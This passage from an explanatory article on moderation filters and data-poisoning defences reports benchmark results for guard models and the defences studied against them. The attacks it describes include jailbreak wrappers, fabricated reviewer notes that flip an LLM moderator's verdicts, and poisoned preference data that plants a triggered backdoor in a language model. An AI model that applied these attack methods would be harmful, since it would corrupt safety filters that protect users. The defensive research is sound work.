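| gpt-oss-120b (general-purpose) | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 seconds | $0.064 |
| Ministral 3B (general-purpose) | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 seconds | $0.029 |

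The guard model's cost falls to $0.004 if it processes messages in batches. Larger models were not clearly better. Waibl and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on replies, and it detected 95.4% of the harmful ones with no false positives, but it took 1.12 seconds and cost $0.95 per thousand. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark with changing moderation rules, likewise found that mid-sized models could handle most routine traffic at much lower cost.

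The false-positive rates in the table are probably lower than they would be on real traffic, because the researchers deliberately left out borderline messages. The test also used only 300 harmless messages, so a measured rate of zero is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, which would mean wrongly blocking 10,000 of every million harmless messages.

The systems did much worse when Waibl and colleagues disguised the requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that wraps a forbidden request in something else, such as a role-play or a code, to get it past a model's safeguards. The researchers also put harmless requests in such wrappers. The typical specialised detector flagged about half of these, while the typical general-purpose model flagged 14.2%. One specialised product, Lakera Guard, caught 95.3% of the attacks but flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. The specialised detectors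 reacted to the wrapper, much as older classifiers reacted to slurs. When requests were drawn as pictures made of text characters, 17 of 19 systems detected fewer than half of them.

Real posts are harder to judge than clear-cut test messages. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) took all 375 million tweets posted on one day in September 2022 and had native speakers label 540,000 of them. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. No classifier could find most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones, and GPT-5.1 had the same problem. Most of the false positives were crude or aggressive tweets that did not attack a protected group. Accuracy was particularly poor for non-European languages.

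The classifiers were more useful for ranking tweets than for deciding which ones were hateful. The 3.2% of tweets that the best classifiers scored highest included about half of the hateful ones. A moderator who read only those would find roughly one hateful tweet in 22, compared with one in 345 in the whole stream. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that companies should use models to choose what people review and let people make the final decision.

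A filter can't judge some messages from the conversation alone. A request for "songs like 'I Deserve to Bleed'" looks like a sign of self-harm unless the filter has information about the song. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (Guo, Bian and colleagues at Apple, 2025) presents a filter called ADRAG that looks up similar messages with known verdicts before it judges a new one. Its model has only 149 million parameters and takes less than 6 milliseconds per message, including the search. On eight collections of messages unlike those it had trained on, it scored on average 3.3% higher than the much larger GPT-4 on a measure that combines misses and false positives. The operator can also update ADRAG for a new song title or slur by adding an example, without retraining the model.

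### Arguing with the filter

Unlike a keyword filter, a language model that reads comments on its verdict can be persuaded to change it. Many platforms combine models with human reviewers. In one arrangement, the model gives a verdict, a reviewer comments on it, and the model decides again. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, tested the effect of a malicious reviewer. They had several models classify messages from two hate-speech collections, then gave each model a fabricated reviewer's comment that argued for the wrong answer.

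In one collection, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, the most effective type of note lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 83.9% to 63.4% and Gemini 2.5's from 84.8% to 43.7%. The accuracy of the small open model Qwen3-8B fell from 75.9% to 22.3%, much worse than guessing, because the notes always pointed to the wrong answer. Notes that merely contradicted the verdict did less damage but still lowered Gemini's accuracy to 64.7%.

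An attacker can use such notes to get hateful messages approved ("whitewashing") or harmless ones condemned ("smearing"). Most of the models were easier to mislead into condemning harmless messages than into approving hateful ones, but Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern. An operator who tests only whether abuse gets through could therefore miss the more serious weakness.

Lu and colleagues tried three defences that need no retraining. One placed a note supporting the correct answer before the attacker's note. This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 22.3% to 53.7%, but mainly because the model called almost everything hateful. It classified 99.8% of the hateful messages correctly, but only 7.6% of the harmless ones. An operator would also have to know the correct answer to write such a note. Asking the model to judge the message afresh and ignore the reviewer raised accuracy to 44.3%, with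 more even results between hateful and harmless messages. Asking it more generally to reconsider raised accuracy to only 28.3%. For another small model, Gemma4-E4B, neither request raised accuracy by as much as three percentage points.

Ordinary users cannot usually write reviewers' notes. The attack could come from a dishonest contractor, a stolen reviewer account, or an appeal form whose text goes straight to the model. If the operator trains the next version of the filter on final verdicts, every decision the attack reverses also becomes a poisoned training example.

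An operator can avoid the problem by sending disputed messages to a person, or to a new session of the model that sees the original conversation but not the reviewer's arguments. But the new session would make the model's usual mistakes, and an honest reviewer could no longer correct them.

### False reports

Users can influence a filter that learns from their reports, even if they never deal with it directly. The spammers who reported their own mail to Gmail as "not spam" were whitewashing it. A group that reports a rival's harmless posts as abuse is smearing them, and a filter that learns from those reports may then block similar posts by anyone.

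ADRAG's collection of examples grows partly from users' reports, so it needs a rule for which reports to accept. In Guo and colleagues' version, a message enters the collection only if it has at least k labels and all of them agree. The labels may come from users, staff or a model that grades messages.

How well this works depends on who reports. Suppose k is three, all three labels come from users, and a tenth of the people who label such messages are malicious. If they act independently of the honest users, a false entry gets the three malicious labels it needs 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. But people choose what to report, and honest users have no reason to label an obscure band's name. Nine in ten of those who do may belong to the attacker's group, which would raise the chance to 0.9³, or 73%. A strict rule also lets attackers block correct entries by disagreeing with them. If a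 tenth of the labels are malicious, they block 27% of correct entries. Requiring a label from staff or a separate model makes false entries harder to plant, because the attacker's accounts can't supply it.

The main experiments with ADRAG showed that misleading examples can do harm, though none included coordinated false reports. In one test collection, 71% of the examples the system looked up were misleading. An earlier version of the model, trained to use examples but not to cope with bad ones, scored 0.471 out of 1 there, compared with 0.528 for a model that used no examples. Training on deliberately misleading examples raised the score to 0.516. *Case as Judge* (2026) similarly reports that the performance of a filter that decides by precedent varied with the accuracy, balance and freshness of its stored cases.

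A successful false report can also prevent its own correction. Once the filter blocks a phrase, other users seldom see it and so seldom report that it is harmless, as with the films that the recommender stopped showing.

### A million messages

To compare the types of filter, suppose users send a million messages, of which 10,000 (1%) are hostile. This rate is between the 0.29% of tweets that Tonneau and colleagues found to be hateful and the 2.7% of random posts on the social network Bluesky that human annotators judged unsafe for *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026).

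Suppose the keyword filter catches 60% of hostile messages and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. Suppose also that the context-sensitive filter, a language model, catches 93%, wrongly blocks 0.5%, and costs 10 cents per thousand messages. The language model's assumed rates are close to those in BELLS-O.

In a cascade, the keyword filter checks every message and passes only those it flags to the language model, which makes the final decision. The two filters' mistakes are related, because a harmless message that contains a slur is difficult for both to classify. We therefore assume that the model wrongly blocks 10% of the harmless messages that the keyword filter flags, far more than its average of 0.5%, and catches 95% of the hostile ones that the keyword filter flags.

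In the last row of the table, a broader word list flags 85% of the hostile messages and 10% of the harmless ones. The model then catches 94% of the hostile messages it receives and wrongly blocks 3% of the harmless ones.

| Filter | Hostile messages caught | Hostile messages missed | Harmless messages blocked | Messages the model reads | Cost of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 6,000 | 4,000 | 19,800 | 0 | $0 |
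| Language model | 9,300 | 700 | 4,950 | 1,000,000 | $100 |
| Cascade | 5,700 | 4,300 | 1,980 | 25,800 | $2.58 |
| Cascade with a broader list | 7,990 | 2,010 | 2,970 | 107,500 | $10.75 |

More than three quarters of the messages that the keyword filter blocks are harmless, compared with about a third for the language model. The cascades block even fewer harmless messages, since both filters must flag a message before it is blocked. But a cascade can never catch a message that its first stage lets through.

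This matters most against an attacker who knows the list. If the senders of all 10,000 hostile messages avoided the listed words, the keyword filter and both cascades would catch none. The language model alone might still catch most of them. The operator can also send the model a random 2% of the messages that the keyword filter did not flag. In the ordinary cascade, this would add 19,484 messages, about 80 of them hostile. It would stop few attacks, but the operator could learn from it which new phrases to add to the list.

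Most recent cascades use a small model as the first stage because it can pass on messages it is unsure about, rather than those that contain certain words. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) combines a model of 147 million parameters with one of 8 billion. When the small model had to be more certain to decide alone, the share of messages sent to the large one rose from about two fifths to three fifths, and the cascade's two quality scores rose by about four and five points. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the numbers a chatbot computes internally while it processes a message, needs even less computation as a first stage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes earlier work in which a probe followed by a language model achieved most of the language model's performance with little more computation than the probe alone.

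At 10 cents per thousand messages, a cascade saves only about $97 per million. Many operators could afford to have a model read everything, so the stronger reason for a cascade is often that it reduces delay. With the ordinary list, 97.4% of users would not have to wait for the model. Nobody is waiting for training data, so there the operator can process messages in cheap batches and run the model on all of them. In the example, this would cut the hostile share of the remaining data from 1% to 0.07%, compared with 0.41% for the keyword filter.

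### Answering a message without learning from it

Because a mistake costs different amounts in different places, one verdict should not decide everything. Let p be the filter's estimate of the probability that a message is hostile, f the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless message, and m the cost of letting a hostile one through. Blocking is the cheaper choice on average if pm is greater than (1 − p)f, which is the same as

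p > f / (f + m)

Suppose that refusing an honest user is four times as bad as answering a hostile one, because the model can usually deal with hostility politely. The operator should then refuse only when p, the probability that a message is hostile, is above 80%. If learning from a hostile message is nine times as bad as losing a harmless one, the operator should leave any message with p above 10% out of the training data. The model would therefore answer a message with a p of 30%, perhaps a question from a Muslim teenager about bullying, but would not learn from it. A plain keyword filter cannot make this distinction because it outputs only yes or no.

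The method depends on p being accurate, and language models are often confident in wrong answers. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a way to predict when a model's verdict is likely to be wrong and pass those cases to a person if the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a review.

Leaving messages out of training without telling users also makes the filter harder to probe. An attacker who gets a refusal knows at once that the message has failed and can try another wording, but a normal answer doesn't show whether the system will learn from the message. Honest users can't tell either, so they can't complain when the filter wrongly excludes their messages.

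Everyone, including attackers, can check the rules in a published keyword list. Instructions for a language model are also easy to publish, but they don't determine how the model will apply them. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that models interpret messages through past uses of language, while the meaning of a phrase depends on who uses it now and in which community. The model's explanations may not help much. Lu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to explain its verdicts after giving it one type of misleading note. For one collection, 33.9% of the explanations justified the final verdict by citing the message itself and did not mention that the note had changed the verdict.

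The cautious threshold for training can exclude more text from some dialects than others, as the blocklist did in C4. Suppose two groups send equal numbers of messages, and the filter holds back 42% from one and 6.2% from the other, the rates that Dodge and colleagues found for African American and White-aligned English. The first group's share of the training data then falls from 50% to 38%, although everyone still gets answers. To notice this, the operator has to compare the share of messages the filter holds back in each dialect and language. People who know those dialects can then review a sample of the held messages and return the harmless ones to the training data.

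## Rejecting suspicious training examples

Content filters have nothing to block in an email full of dictionary words or in a dishonest thumbs-up. An example filter tests whether the numbers in a training example look like those of honest data, whatever its subject. For a spam filter, these numbers might be how often each word occurs in an email, together with the label a user gave it. The system does not learn from examples that fail the test.

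### A region of allowed examples

Wang and colleagues treat every filter for suspicious examples as a region in the space of possible examples. The model takes its usual gradient step on examples inside the region and skips the rest. They assume the attacker knows the boundary and so sends only examples that the filter will accept. A filter therefore protects the model only to the extent that it limits the damage an attacker can do with accepted examples.

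They analysed four filters. In the table, x is an example's list of features, ‖x‖ is the size of x, and y is the example's label, +1 or −1. The centres μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of honest examples labelled +1 and −1, and μ_y is the centre for the example's own label.

| Filter | An example is allowed if |
|---|---|
| Size limit | ‖x‖ ≤ R |
| Trusted annotator | ‖x‖ ≤ R and y = g(x), the annotator's label |
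| Distance from the class centre | ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ τ |
| Slab | −τ ≤ (μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y) ≤ τ |

The operator chooses R and τ. The size limit also applies to the last two filters. The slab filter measures how far an example is from its class centre only along the line that joins the two centres. The allowed region for each label is therefore a flat slice of space, which gives the filter its name.

### What an attacker can reach

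For logistic regression, an example x with the label −1 has the same effect as −x with the label +1. We can therefore draw each example as an arrow, yx, where y is the label, and learning from the example always moves the model in the direction of the arrow. The attacker wants to move the model from its current parameters to a target θ*, using only allowed arrows. Wang and colleagues distinguish three regimes.

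In the easy regime, the region contains a line segment that starts at the origin and points from the current model towards the target. The attacker can then use arrows of any length up to some maximum, all in the right direction. Each one closes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, and shorter arrows near the end avoid overshooting. The number of poisoned examples needed is at most

C log(λ/ε)

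where λ is the size of θ*, ε is how close the attacker wants to get, and C is a constant that depends on the filter and the learning rate.

A size limit only slows an attacker down. A ball around the origin contains short vectors in every direction, so the attacker is always in the easy regime. Suppose the target has size 1 and lies at a distance of 2 from the current model, with a learning rate of 0.1. If the size limit R is 1, the formulas in the proof show that each poisoned example can close at least 1.9% of the remaining gap, so the attacker needs at most about 121 examples to get ten times closer. Halving R raises this bound to about 209.

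In the hard regime, all the allowed arrows lie within a convex region (one without dents or holes) that contains no point in the direction of the target, so no combination of them can add up to the change the attacker wants. For instance, if every allowed arrow points at least partly east, no number of them will move the model due west.

Between these two regimes, the filter allows updates in the direction the attacker wants, but not small ones. Wang and colleagues give an example with one parameter, which the attacker wants to raise from 0.5 to 1 with a learning rate of 1. An attacker who can choose x freely needs one example, with x ≈ 1.63. If the filter allows only x = 10, the attacker needs at least 8 examples, because the model already fits such examples well and each one barely changes the parameter. If it allows only x = 20, the attacker needs at least 551. If it allows only x = 2.5,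 the first example raises the parameter to 1.06 and further ones raise it more, so the attacker can never reach exactly 1. For an attacker who doesn't need an exact value, 1.06 may be good enough.

### Why distance between the classes matters

The filters based on class centres can fall into any of the three regimes, depending on τ and the target. Suppose a spam filter uses one feature, which averages 3 for spam and −3 for legitimate mail, and accepts training examples within 2 of their class centre. Accepted spam has values from 1 to 5, and accepted legitimate mail from −5 to −1. Every allowed arrow is positive, so no attacker can lower the filter's weight. If the operator widens the limit to 4, the filter accepts an email labelled "spam" with a value of −1. The region of allowed arrows now includes the origin and points on both sides of it, and the attack becomes easy.

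Now suppose the averages are only 0.5 and −0.5, and honest emails still vary by 2 in either direction. A filter that keeps all the honest spam has to accept values from −1.5 to 2.5, a range that includes the origin. The operator can block the attack only by discarding much of the honest data. This is the main reason these filters work well when the classes are far apart and poorly when they are close together.

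The slab filter has an advantage when there are more features. Suppose the averages are again 3 and −3, and a second feature, email length, varies by up to 10 in both classes and is unrelated to spam. A filter on distance from the centre must allow a distance of about 10 to keep unusually long and short emails. The origin is only 3 from each centre, so the attack is easy again. The slab filter ignores length, so it can keep its narrow limits on the first feature. The attacker can still send very long spam, up to the size limit, to teach the model that length is a sign of spam, although this also strengthens the weight on the first feature.

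Whether a trusted annotator helps depends on what the attacker wants. If the annotator's labels follow a simple linear rule, the allowed vectors fill the half of the ball that agrees with the rule. The attacker cannot reverse the rule, but can easily make the model rely far too much on one suspicious word, because that change points partly in the rule's direction. The dictionary emails that ruined SpamBayes would have passed this filter because they really were spam.

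### Tests on four datasets

Wang and colleagues tested three of the filters on the tumour and film-review data mentioned earlier, and on two sets of images with 784 features each. One set showed handwritten 1s and 7s, the other bags and sandals. They left out the trusted annotator because they had no suitable source of labels.

In one series of tests, the attacker added between 80 and 200 poisoned examples at the end of the stream to try to turn the model into its exact opposite. The attacks mostly came close to this when the filters were loose and failed when they were tight, broadly as the theory predicts. The size limit was the weakest filter, and the slab filter was potentially the strongest because it could keep 70% to 80% of the honest examples and still be in the hard regime.

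In another series of experiments, the attacker supplied 10% of the stream and tried to cause errors throughout. The slab filter worked best on all four datasets. Filtering by distance from the centre beat the size limit on the tumours and both sets of images, but not on the film reviews. Error rates were lowest on the tumours, which were easy to separate, and highest on the film reviews. The images had the most features, but they were all centred and similar in size, which probably helped.

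The filters usually did best when they kept 70% or 90% of the honest examples. Tighter limits discarded so much honest data that the model learned slowly, while looser ones let the poisoned examples take effect quickly. In a stream of 1,000 examples with 100 poisoned ones, these settings would discard 270 or 90 honest examples, respectively.

The honest examples that a filter discards are the ones furthest from the average, not a random sample. If 5% of users write their legitimate mail in a second language, a filter could reject all of it and still keep 90% of honest mail overall. The first correct reports of a new kind of scam may also look like outliers. Average error rates like those in these tests can hide such losses, so an operator should review rejected examples in the same way as messages that a content filter holds back.

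### The need for clean data

Wang and colleagues calculated the class centres from a separate set of examples that the attacker could not tamper with. An operator who has always collected data from the public may have no such set. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) studies what happens when the operator fits the filter to already poisoned data.

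"Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses" tested five filters. Two removed examples far from the centre of their class, measured either directly or along the line joining the two class centres (the "slab" filter). The other three removed, respectively, examples with a high loss under a model trained on all the data, examples that did not fit the main patterns of variation in the data, and examples far from their five nearest neighbours. Despite these filters, attacks with 3% poisoned data raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

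The nearest-neighbour test is the easiest to evade. A single strange example stands out, but if the attacker submits six identical copies, each has five neighbours at a distance of zero. The filters based on averages are less sensitive to small groups, so the attacker has to search for harmful examples that stay within their limits. One way is to start from a "decoy", a model that fits the training data well but makes many mistakes on new data. The attacker then looks for examples that pass the filter and lead training to the decoy. The decoy can fit these poisoned examples well, so removing examples with a high loss may not help.

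The filters stopped the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried, because the attacks' designers had not taken filters into account. A filter that stops a published attack may therefore offer little protection against an attack designed to evade it.

These results are for linear models trained once on a fixed dataset, and the attacker knew both the clean training data and the test data. When Wang and colleagues adapted one of the attacks to online learning, it was ineffective because it did not account for the order in which the model sees examples. Fitting a filter to contaminated data is still a weakness, however, and other attacks could exploit it in online learning.

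People can check a few thousand examples by hand to make a clean set, but it goes out of date. If the class centres stay fixed, the filter will reject more and more of honest users' data as their behaviour changes. If the operator recalculates the centres from newly accepted examples, an attacker can gradually shift them.

### Testing the effect of each example

An operator can judge a training example by measuring its effect on the model, rather than by whether it looks normal. Nelson and colleagues proposed this defence, which they called "reject on negative impact" (RONI), along with their attacks on SpamBayes. RONI trains the filter with and without the candidate email, then compares how many mistakes each version makes on emails whose correct labels are known. If adding the email causes significantly more mistakes, RONI excludes it from training.

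In their test, each small filter trained on 20 emails and classified 50 others. They repeated this five times for each candidate and averaged the results. Every dictionary email made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while ordinary spam emails made it misjudge at most 4.4 more. A threshold between these two numbers caught all the attack emails without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam emails. Small training sets make harmful emails easier to detect, because one email among 20 has a much larger effect than one among 10,000.

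In a larger follow-up, RONI also caught every dictionary email, but it rejected about 3% of ordinary messages when there was no attack. The share of legitimate mail that the filter recognised fell from 97% to 95%, though the share of spam it recognised rose from 80% to 87%, presumably because some of the rejected emails had made it worse at detecting spam. Training with RONI took roughly a hundred times as long. RONI might also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam if they resemble legitimate mail.

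RONI was much less effective against the contractor who wants to block a rival's bid. The emails in that attack affect one future message, and the test emails may contain nothing like that message. In the follow-up, RONI caught only 7% of the attack emails when the attacker guessed a tenth of the words in the bid, and 25% when the attacker knew them all.

RONI can also miss examples that do harm only together. Of the roughly 29 wrongly labelled messages that defeated the one-parameter spam filter, the first lowered the weight only from 2 to 1.91, which does not change the classification of any email. If RONI tests each message separately against the original filter, it will count no additional mistakes and accept them all. The operator could test them as a batch, but would then have to either discard the whole batch, including any honest examples, or work out which examples did the damage.

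*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes an attack called StingRay that exploits this weakness. In one version, the attacker has written a malicious Android app and wants a malware detector to accept it. The attacker takes harmless apps and gives each about ten features of the malicious one, such as permission to read the user's contacts. The attacker cannot choose the labels, but the added features rarely change them. When the researchers submitted more than 10,000 such apps to VirusTotal, 89% of those based on apps it had rated harmless were still rated harmless. Before using an app, the attacker runs much the same test as RONI, estimating how much the app would damage the detector on its own and discarding it if the effect is too large.

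The paper also proposes a version of RONI for operators who already know of one mistake, such as a malicious app that got through. It measures how each training example affects the classification of that app alone. This helps to trace an attack after the damage is done, but it still tests examples one at a time and can miss a group of examples that each have little effect.

### Filters on preference data

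Running RONI on a language model would require a separate training run for every rating or small batch of ratings, which is impractical for a large model. Researchers have instead tried tests that need less computation and flag unusual examples, but these have worked poorly so far.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, poisoned a dataset of 42,537 comparisons between harmless and harmful responses. They reversed the preferences in some comparisons and added a trigger to the prompts, to plant a backdoor for harmful responses. Poisoning the 0.5% of comparisons (about 212) on which a model trained on clean data had the strongest preferences made Llama 2 7B about as harmful as poisoning 4% chosen at random. GPT-4 rated the responses 3.42 and 3.43 respectively, on a scale from 1 to 5.

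They then tried to find the poisoned comparisons when these made up 5% of the data. One detector looked for examples that stood out in the model's internal representations, and another for clusters of examples with similar gradients. Both had worked on image classifiers, but neither separated the poisoned comparisons from the clean ones. Removing the 10% of comparisons with the highest loss missed most of the poisoned ones. Removing the 10% with the lowest loss caught about 60% of those chosen by the strength of the clean model's preference, but did poorly against those chosen at random or by their gradients. An operator who doesn't know how the attacker chose the comparisons can't tell whether to remove those with the highest or lowest loss, and removing both groups would discard a fifth of the data.

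A trusted annotator may not help with preferences either. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) attacked image generators that learn from people's choices between two pictures. Their attacker submits the pictures but doesn't control the choice. One picture in each pair looks ordinary but contains tiny changes that make image-scoring software treat it as if it showed something else, such as blood. The other is simply a worse picture. In a small study of 120 pairs, the majority of three annotators preferred the manipulated picture 91.67% of the time and marked only 0.83% of such pictures as suspicious. Because the annotators labelled the pairs honestly, a check for wrong labels would keep them.

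Duan and colleagues also tested six statistical detectors. When set to flag 1% of honest pairs, each caught less than 7% of the poisoned ones. At 5%, the best caught 23.8%, and some did worse than flagging pairs at random. In a collection of 10,000 pairs, 200 of them poisoned, the best detector at the 5% setting would remove about 48 poisoned pairs and 490 honest ones, leaving 152 poisoned pairs. Even this may overstate the detector's ability, because a different image generator had produced the poisoned pictures, and the detector may have been partly detecting that difference. In a similar test on models that answer questions about images, Jian and Yang found that three filters were poor at distinguishing the altered training images from clean ones.

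The defence by Yang and colleagues that removes the K most influential comparisons avoids the need to recognise poison, and requires no clean data. It scores each comparison by β‖v‖, the size of the change that a swap would cause. In effect this is a size limit on comparisons. It can't make a target unreachable, but it limits how far a given number of swaps can move the model. If the attacker swaps at most K of N comparisons, the swaps that survive can change the average gradient by no more than

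Kδ / (N − K)

where δ is the highest score among the comparisons that remain. The operator also has to accept the error that comes from losing K comparisons.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 comparisons. The attacker had swapped 30% of them, far more than the researchers expect in practice. They measured how much the resulting model's preferences differed from those of a model trained on clean data, with 0 meaning no difference. When the attacker swapped the highest-scoring comparisons, the defence cut the difference from 0.155 to 0.018. It helped much less against an attacker who chose swaps to reach a particular target. Combining it with a penalty for moving far from the starting model reduced the difference to 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone.

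The operator has to choose K without knowing how many labels the attacker has swapped. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. If it is too high, the operator needlessly discards honest comparisons, and in tests with fewer swapped labels the defence could do more harm than the attack.

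## Identifying malicious and coordinated users

A poisoned example that looks honest by itself may look suspicious next to the same person's other submissions. Operators can therefore judge users instead of single examples, and check whether many accounts behave as if one person ran them. This gives operators more evidence than filtering examples one at a time, but mistakes do more harm because the operator may discard everything an honest person has contributed.

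### Judging a user's whole record

Suppose a test flags 60% of a troll's messages and 20% of an honest user's. If 1% of users are trolls and everyone writes equally often, only about 3% of flagged messages come from trolls, so the test is nearly useless for judging a single message.

The test works much better if the operator applies it to ten messages from each user and accuses anyone with at least five flags. If the test flags each message with probability p, the chance of at least k flags in n messages is

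Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j from k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j messages out of n. For five flags in ten messages, the result is 83% for a troll and 3.3% for an honest user. A troll gets six flags on average and an honest user two, and over ten messages chance seldom closes that gap.

Even so, most of the accusations are wrong, because honest users are so much more numerous. Among 100,000 users, the operator would accuse 834 of the 1,000 trolls and 3,247 honest people, so only about one accusation in five would be right. The operator can demand more flags or wait for more messages:

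| Messages per user | Flags needed | Trolls caught | Honest users accused | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 83% | 3.3% | 20% |
| 10 | 6 | 63% | 0.6% | 50% |
| 10 | 7 | 38% | 0.09% | 82% |
| 20 | 10 | 87% | 0.3% | 77% |

Waiting until users have a record gives the best results, but trolls' messages may affect the system in the meantime unless the operator keeps new users' data out of training.

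These numbers hold only if the test's mistakes about one person are unrelated, and often they are not. Suppose the test flags 40% of honest messages in a particular dialect instead of 20%. With the five-flag rule, the operator would accuse 37% of the honest people who write in that dialect. Doubling the flag rate therefore raises the accusation rate elevenfold. A troll who misbehaves in only half of their messages also gets flagged 40% of the time, so the operator cannot use the test to distinguish that troll from an honest speaker of the dialect.

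Trolls can also avoid building up a record by opening a new account every few messages. An operator that strips users' identities from the data before training, as Anthropic does with ratings, has to check users' records before removing their identities.

### Helpers and trolls in SafetyMix

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, built a benchmark called SafetyMix to compare two kinds of methods, those that assess individual examples and those that assess users. Users supply chat messages and label them, and a classifier has to learn from this data which messages are hostile. The messages come from a collection of 30,000 written by crowdworkers. Half are ordinary, and the other half are deliberately difficult to classify, such as hostile remarks without swear words.

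The researchers divided the messages among simulated users, about ten each. Half of the users were "helpers", who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls of one type. Each run used only 200 training messages, or about 20 users, to keep the task hard. They then tested the classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, giving hostile and safe messages equal weight so that guessing would give a 50% error rate.

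All the defences start with the same cross-check. The operator splits the training data into several parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses it to predict the labels in the part left out. Per-example removal discards each message whose label disagrees with the prediction. Per-user removal discards all of a user's messages if too many of the labels disagree with the predictions. The combined method discards all messages from the worst users, then removes individual suspicious messages from the remaining users.

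A fourth method, the soft score, lets a user's record influence the verdict on each message without deciding it. Let y be 1 if the user labelled message x hostile and 0 if they labelled it safe, and let p be the model's estimate of the probability that it is hostile. Then

f(x) = yp + (1 − y)(1 − p)

is the probability that the model gives to the user's own label. The score is

score(x) = w f(x) + (1 − w) g

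where g is the average of f over the user's other messages and w sets the balance between the two. The operator removes messages whose score is below a threshold. Suppose w is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5, and the model finds a label slightly doubtful, with f = 0.4. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the message scores 0.65 and stays. If they average 0.3, it scores 0.35 and goes.

The table gives the resulting error rates. "Perfect removal" means that the researchers used their knowledge of who the trolls were to remove exactly the bad data.

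| Type of troll | No defence | Per-example | Per-user | Combined | Soft score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: reverses 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master: the same, with difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Safe: marks everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe: marks everything hostile | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
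| Lazy: labels at random 80% of the time | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Gaslight: difficult hostile messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |
| No trolls | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |

Of the four defences, the combined method had the lowest or joint lowest error rate against every type of troll, although the rate was still higher than with perfect removal. Per-user removal, which looks only at the user's record, did worse than per-example removal against ordinary trolls, partly because it threw away the fifth of their labels that were correct. The combined method also discarded a lot of good data. Against ordinary trolls, it found 83% of the troll examples, but only 54% of the examples it removed were troll examples.

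Ju and colleagues also tried reversing suspicious labels instead of removing the messages. This worked worse than removal against ordinary trolls, with an error rate of 23%, but slightly better against those who marked everything safe or everything hostile. Wrongly accusing an honest user does more harm under reversal than under removal, because reversal turns the user's correct label into a false one.

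With gaslight trolls, every removal method did worse than no defence. One likely reason is that the cross-check also learns from the trolls' examples. If about one in ten of the helpers' messages were hostile, as in the original collection, then hostile messages marked safe outnumbered those marked hostile by about ten to one. The model would therefore tend to disagree with the honest labels and remove the examples that carried them. The results for per-example removal fit this explanation. It found only 12% of the troll examples, and 71% of the examples it removed did not come from trolls.

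Against gaslight trolls, per-user removal reportedly removed 63% of the troll examples and no others, yet the error rate rose from 21% to 38%. Ju and colleagues suggest that the mix of difficult messages and one-sided labels causes the trouble, but they do not explain why removing only bad data would make a classifier worse. The gaslight experiment should be repeated with more than 20 users per run. Its results matter in practice because a system that treats every message it receives as acceptable conversation gives all its trolls the same advantage.

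Half of SafetyMix's users are trolls, a much larger share than most services face. With fewer trolls, the cross-check would learn from cleaner data and misclassify fewer messages, but a larger share of the users it flagged would be honest.

### Conversations with BlenderBot 3

To check the approach on real users, Ju and colleagues took conversations that members of the public had held with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from their employer, Meta. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the human messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. That makes about 13% of all messages rude or inappropriate. (The rest of the poor messages were mostly nonsense or ignored what the bot had said.)

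For the test, three crowdworkers labelled each of 527 messages from 81 conversations. The researchers then tried to find the bad messages with an existing classifier for hostile language. They compared its result for each message alone with a soft score that also used the person's other messages. The soft score did better at various weightings of the message against the person's other messages.

These conversations averaged six or seven human messages, so even a brief record helps. But the experiment measured only how well the methods found bad messages. Nobody retrained BlenderBot on the cleaned data. The result also does not cover dishonest ratings, because the people in these conversations had not supplied labels, and a person who is rude to a chatbot can still rate its answers honestly.

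### Accounts that act together

When an attacker spreads the work over many accounts, each account's record looks normal, and the pattern appears only when the operator compares them. Suppose 1% of a network's users like a page over a month, at evenly spread times. The chance that a particular user likes it within a particular two-hour window is about 1 in 36,000. The chance that the same user likes three such unrelated pages, each within its own two-hour window, is about 1 in 47 trillion. If 300 accounts like the same three pages in those same windows, they are almost certainly not acting independently.

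*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) used this kind of coincidence to find fake Likes on Facebook, which spammers produced for profit. It draws a graph with users on one side, pages on the other, and a line for each Like, marked with its time. It uses no other data, so it needs no information about what the pages contain or what the users write. It searches the graph for "lockstep" behaviour, which a patent on the same idea, *Detection of lockstep behavior*, describes as users liking similar groups of pages within a given period.

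A rule of this type has four settings: the minimum number of accounts, the minimum number of pages, the share of those pages that each account must have liked, and the length of the time window. The window applies to each page separately, so a group that likes one page on Monday morning and another on Thursday night still matches if its members like each page within the same window.

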